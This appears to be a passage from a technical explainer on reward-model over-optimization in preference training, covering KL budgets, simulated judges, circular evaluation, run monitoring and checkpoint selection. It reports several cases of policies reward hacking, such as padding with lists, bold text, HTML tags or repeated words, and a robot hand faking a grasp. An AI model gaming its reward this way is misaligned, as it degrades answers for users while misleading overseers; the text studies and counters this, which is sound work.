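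Because p is hard to measure, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. Suppose a developer found that quality peaked at a KL of 5 with a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons. Four times as many comparisons would raise log(pM) by log 4, or about 1.4, which suggests a new budget of 6.4. Aouad and colleagues prove that a carefully chosen set of comparisons can achieve a similar gain, but with √(2M) in place of 2M inside the logarithm, so quadrupling M adds only 0.7. The developer could reasonably start looking for the new peak between 5.7 and 6.4.

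To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold judge. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, used the proxy to pick the best of N for N up to 8,192 (a KL of about 8), and recorded the highest average gold gain. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by their proxy scores to approximate the ideal KL-penalized policy. In the noisy condition, they sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

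The table shows how much of the variation in peak gain each formula explains (R²), using ten dataset sizes per row:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

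The predicted formula, √(log M), fits clearly better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but its fit barely differs from that of log M. Statistical tests favour √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but can't distinguish between them for the smallest proxy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

Larger datasets had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest had 600 comparisons from two prompts, which gave the proxy a single training update, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. More comparisons therefore also meant more varied prompts and longer training. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same data worked no better than one, which suggests that the extra updates alone don't explain the gains, though the variety of prompts might. The fits test how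 the peak gain grows with data, not whether the peak comes at the recommended KL. The researchers also located each peak using gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

With a pretrained reward model, M is the number of comparisons the model was trained on. Using it to label another million pairs may help the policy fit the reward model's labels more closely, but it adds no new information about what people prefer.

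### What a simulated judge leaves out

An experiment with a simulated gold judge measures only the damage caused by differences between the proxy and the judge. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also differ from what people actually want. Human raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they intended. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it had grasped a ball.

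If the judge and the proxy both overrate long answers, longer answers also look like progress in the simulation. A single model with fixed preferences can't represent disagreement among people. A simulation can show that over-optimization happens and which methods delay it, but the KL at which its gold score peaks is weak evidence of where human ratings would peak. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

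Tasks with an outside measure of quality fill part of this gap. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. The reward models had learned from human preferences, which came from clinical psychologists for the counselling task. Reward rose throughout both runs, but the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

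The policies had also become repetitive. About 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

Baldo and colleagues then had a language model read samples of the policy's responses every five steps and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The policy trained with these penalties had final benchmark scores of 3.80 and 60.5. The policy trained without them had higher reward-model scores, so selecting by those scores would have picked the worse policy on both tasks.

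School mathematics allows an even clearer test, because the answers are right or wrong. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen policies on scores from a language-model judge that was given the correct answer. The judge's scores for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy rose sharply, but the policy's true accuracy peaked early and its answers filled with needless brackets and HTML tags. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without any penalty fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent at the end.

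### Circular evaluation

Evaluation is circular when the same reward model, or a close relative, both labels the data and grades the trained policy. Suppose bold text adds 0.9 points to a response's score, as in an earlier example, and training raises the share of responses with bold text from 20 to 80 percent. The policy's average score rises by 0.54 points from the formatting alone. This gain will look like improvement under the annotating reward model and any other grader with the same bias.

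*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores from the reward model that guided the output can differ from an outside judge's scores. The researchers used Skywork-Reward-V2 models to steer language models that fill in a masked text several words at a time, then scored the output with the same reward models. They report a relative improvement of about 33 percent over the previous best method. On RewardBench 2 prompts, the score from LMUnit, an outside judge, rose only from 4.19 to 4.22.

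The 33 percent figure has little meaning because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. In one comparison by Tejaswi and colleagues, the score rose from 1.87 to 2.44, a gain of 30 percent. Adding 10 to every score would turn the same gain into 5 percent. They included LMUnit to detect over-optimization, and it did. The LMUnit score collapsed when they used more than four steering updates at each stage of generation.

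Using the same reward model to label preference data and evaluate the results is legitimate when a study measures how well an algorithm optimizes a known judge. The simulations by Sun and colleagues and the summarization experiments by Ackermann and colleagues are examples. The summarization experiments could also reveal over-optimization, because the online policies trained on a smaller reward model's scores rather than the gold scores. Such studies can support the conclusion that a method recovers the judge's preferences better than DPO does, but not that it produces better answers.

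Random noise causes a milder form of circularity. If a judge's scores vary randomly and a developer picks the higher-scoring of two equally good responses, the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the noise. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) removes this bias by using some of the scores to choose the winner and the rest to grade it. With three scores per response, two are used to choose and the third to grade, and each score is held out in turn.

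Rescoring works for a language-model judge whose scores vary independently between calls. It can't correct a preference that appears in every score, and it adds nothing when a reward model returns the same number each time.

### Monitoring a training run

Before training, the developer should set aside a few hundred prompts that appear nowhere in the training data and write down the rule for stopping. At each checkpoint, the procedure is:

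1. Generate one response to every prompt, with the same sampling settings each time. Space the first checkpoints closely, since DPO runs can peak early.
2. Record the annotating reward model's average score and the KL divergence from the reference model. To estimate the KL, take the log of the policy's probability for each new response minus the log of the reference model's, then average over the responses. The responses must come from the current policy, not from the dataset.
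3. Record the average length, the share of responses with lists or bold text, and the most common opening words.
4. Score the responses with an unrelated reward model. Report how often the checkpoint beats the starting policy on the same prompt, not the average score.
5. Read about 30 responses together. A list of features drawn up in advance wouldn't have included "galactic".
6. At selected checkpoints, have people compare the responses with the starting policy's, blind and in random order, as in the label audit.

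In online training, a rising gradient norm can also be a warning sign. Ackermann and colleagues saw it rise in the mathematics experiment as the policy began to exploit the judge. But scores can also be wrong in flat regions, as the previous section noted, so this sign can miss exploitation.

Human evaluations are often too small to detect a decline in quality. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, keeps its training reward separate from the automatic evaluators used for testing, which is good practice. But its human comparison covers only 30 prompts, and one of the paper's authors was the only annotator. With 30 prompts, a 95 percent confidence interval around a 50 percent win rate extends 18 percentage points either way.

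Evidence on stopping rules is encouraging but limited. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs based on their scores on outside evaluations. In a simulated mix of healthy and over-optimized runs, 98 percent of the runs it flagged were over-optimized, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. A simpler rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many over-optimized runs. *EvalStop* hasn't yet been tested on real training records. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trained policies and found that stopping early based on its own detector's signal produced higher win rates than a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge.

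### Choosing a checkpoint

Suppose the developer sets two rules in advance. Training stops when the win rate from the unrelated reward model has fallen at two checkpoints in a row. The developer then keeps the earliest checkpoint whose human win rate is within one standard error of the best. All the figures below are invented, and each human win rate comes from 300 comparisons with the starting policy:

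| Step | KL | Annotating model's score | Mean length (words) | Responses with lists (%) | Win rate, unrelated reward model (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 210 | 18 | – | – |
| 200 | 3 | 1.1 | 225 | 20 | 59 | 57 |
| 400 | 8 | 1.9 | 240 | 24 | 66 | 63 |
| 600 | 15 | 2.5 | 275 | 37 | 68 | 64 |
| 800 | 25 | 3.0 | 330 | 58 | 67 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.4 | 410 | 81 | 64 | 51 |

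The win rate measured by the unrelated model falls at steps 800 and 1,000, so training stops there. The annotating model's score is highest at step 1,000, but people like that checkpoint no better than the starting policy. The unrelated model's win rate is highest at step 600. It is late to show the decline, falling by one point at step 800 when the human win rate falls by seven, perhaps because the unrelated model shares some of the annotating model's bias towards lists.

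The best human win rate is 64 percent, with a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 300), or 2.8 points. Any checkpoint above 61.2 percent is within one standard error of the best and qualifies, and the earliest is step 400. People can't reliably tell its quality from that of step 600, and it has drifted about half as far from the reference model.

The 63 percent may be slightly too high, because the same votes helped to select the checkpoint. If all five trained checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would exceed the true rate by about 3 points on average. Testing step 400 alone with new prompts and new votes gives an unbiased figure.

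The same records allow a fair comparison between two values of η. A larger η usually moves the policy further in the same number of steps, so comparing both runs at step 400 confuses the effect of the targets with how far the policy has moved. The developer should plot each run's human win rate against its KL. If the points lie on one curve, the new η changed only how fast the policy moved along it, and training for longer or shorter at the old value would have worked as well.
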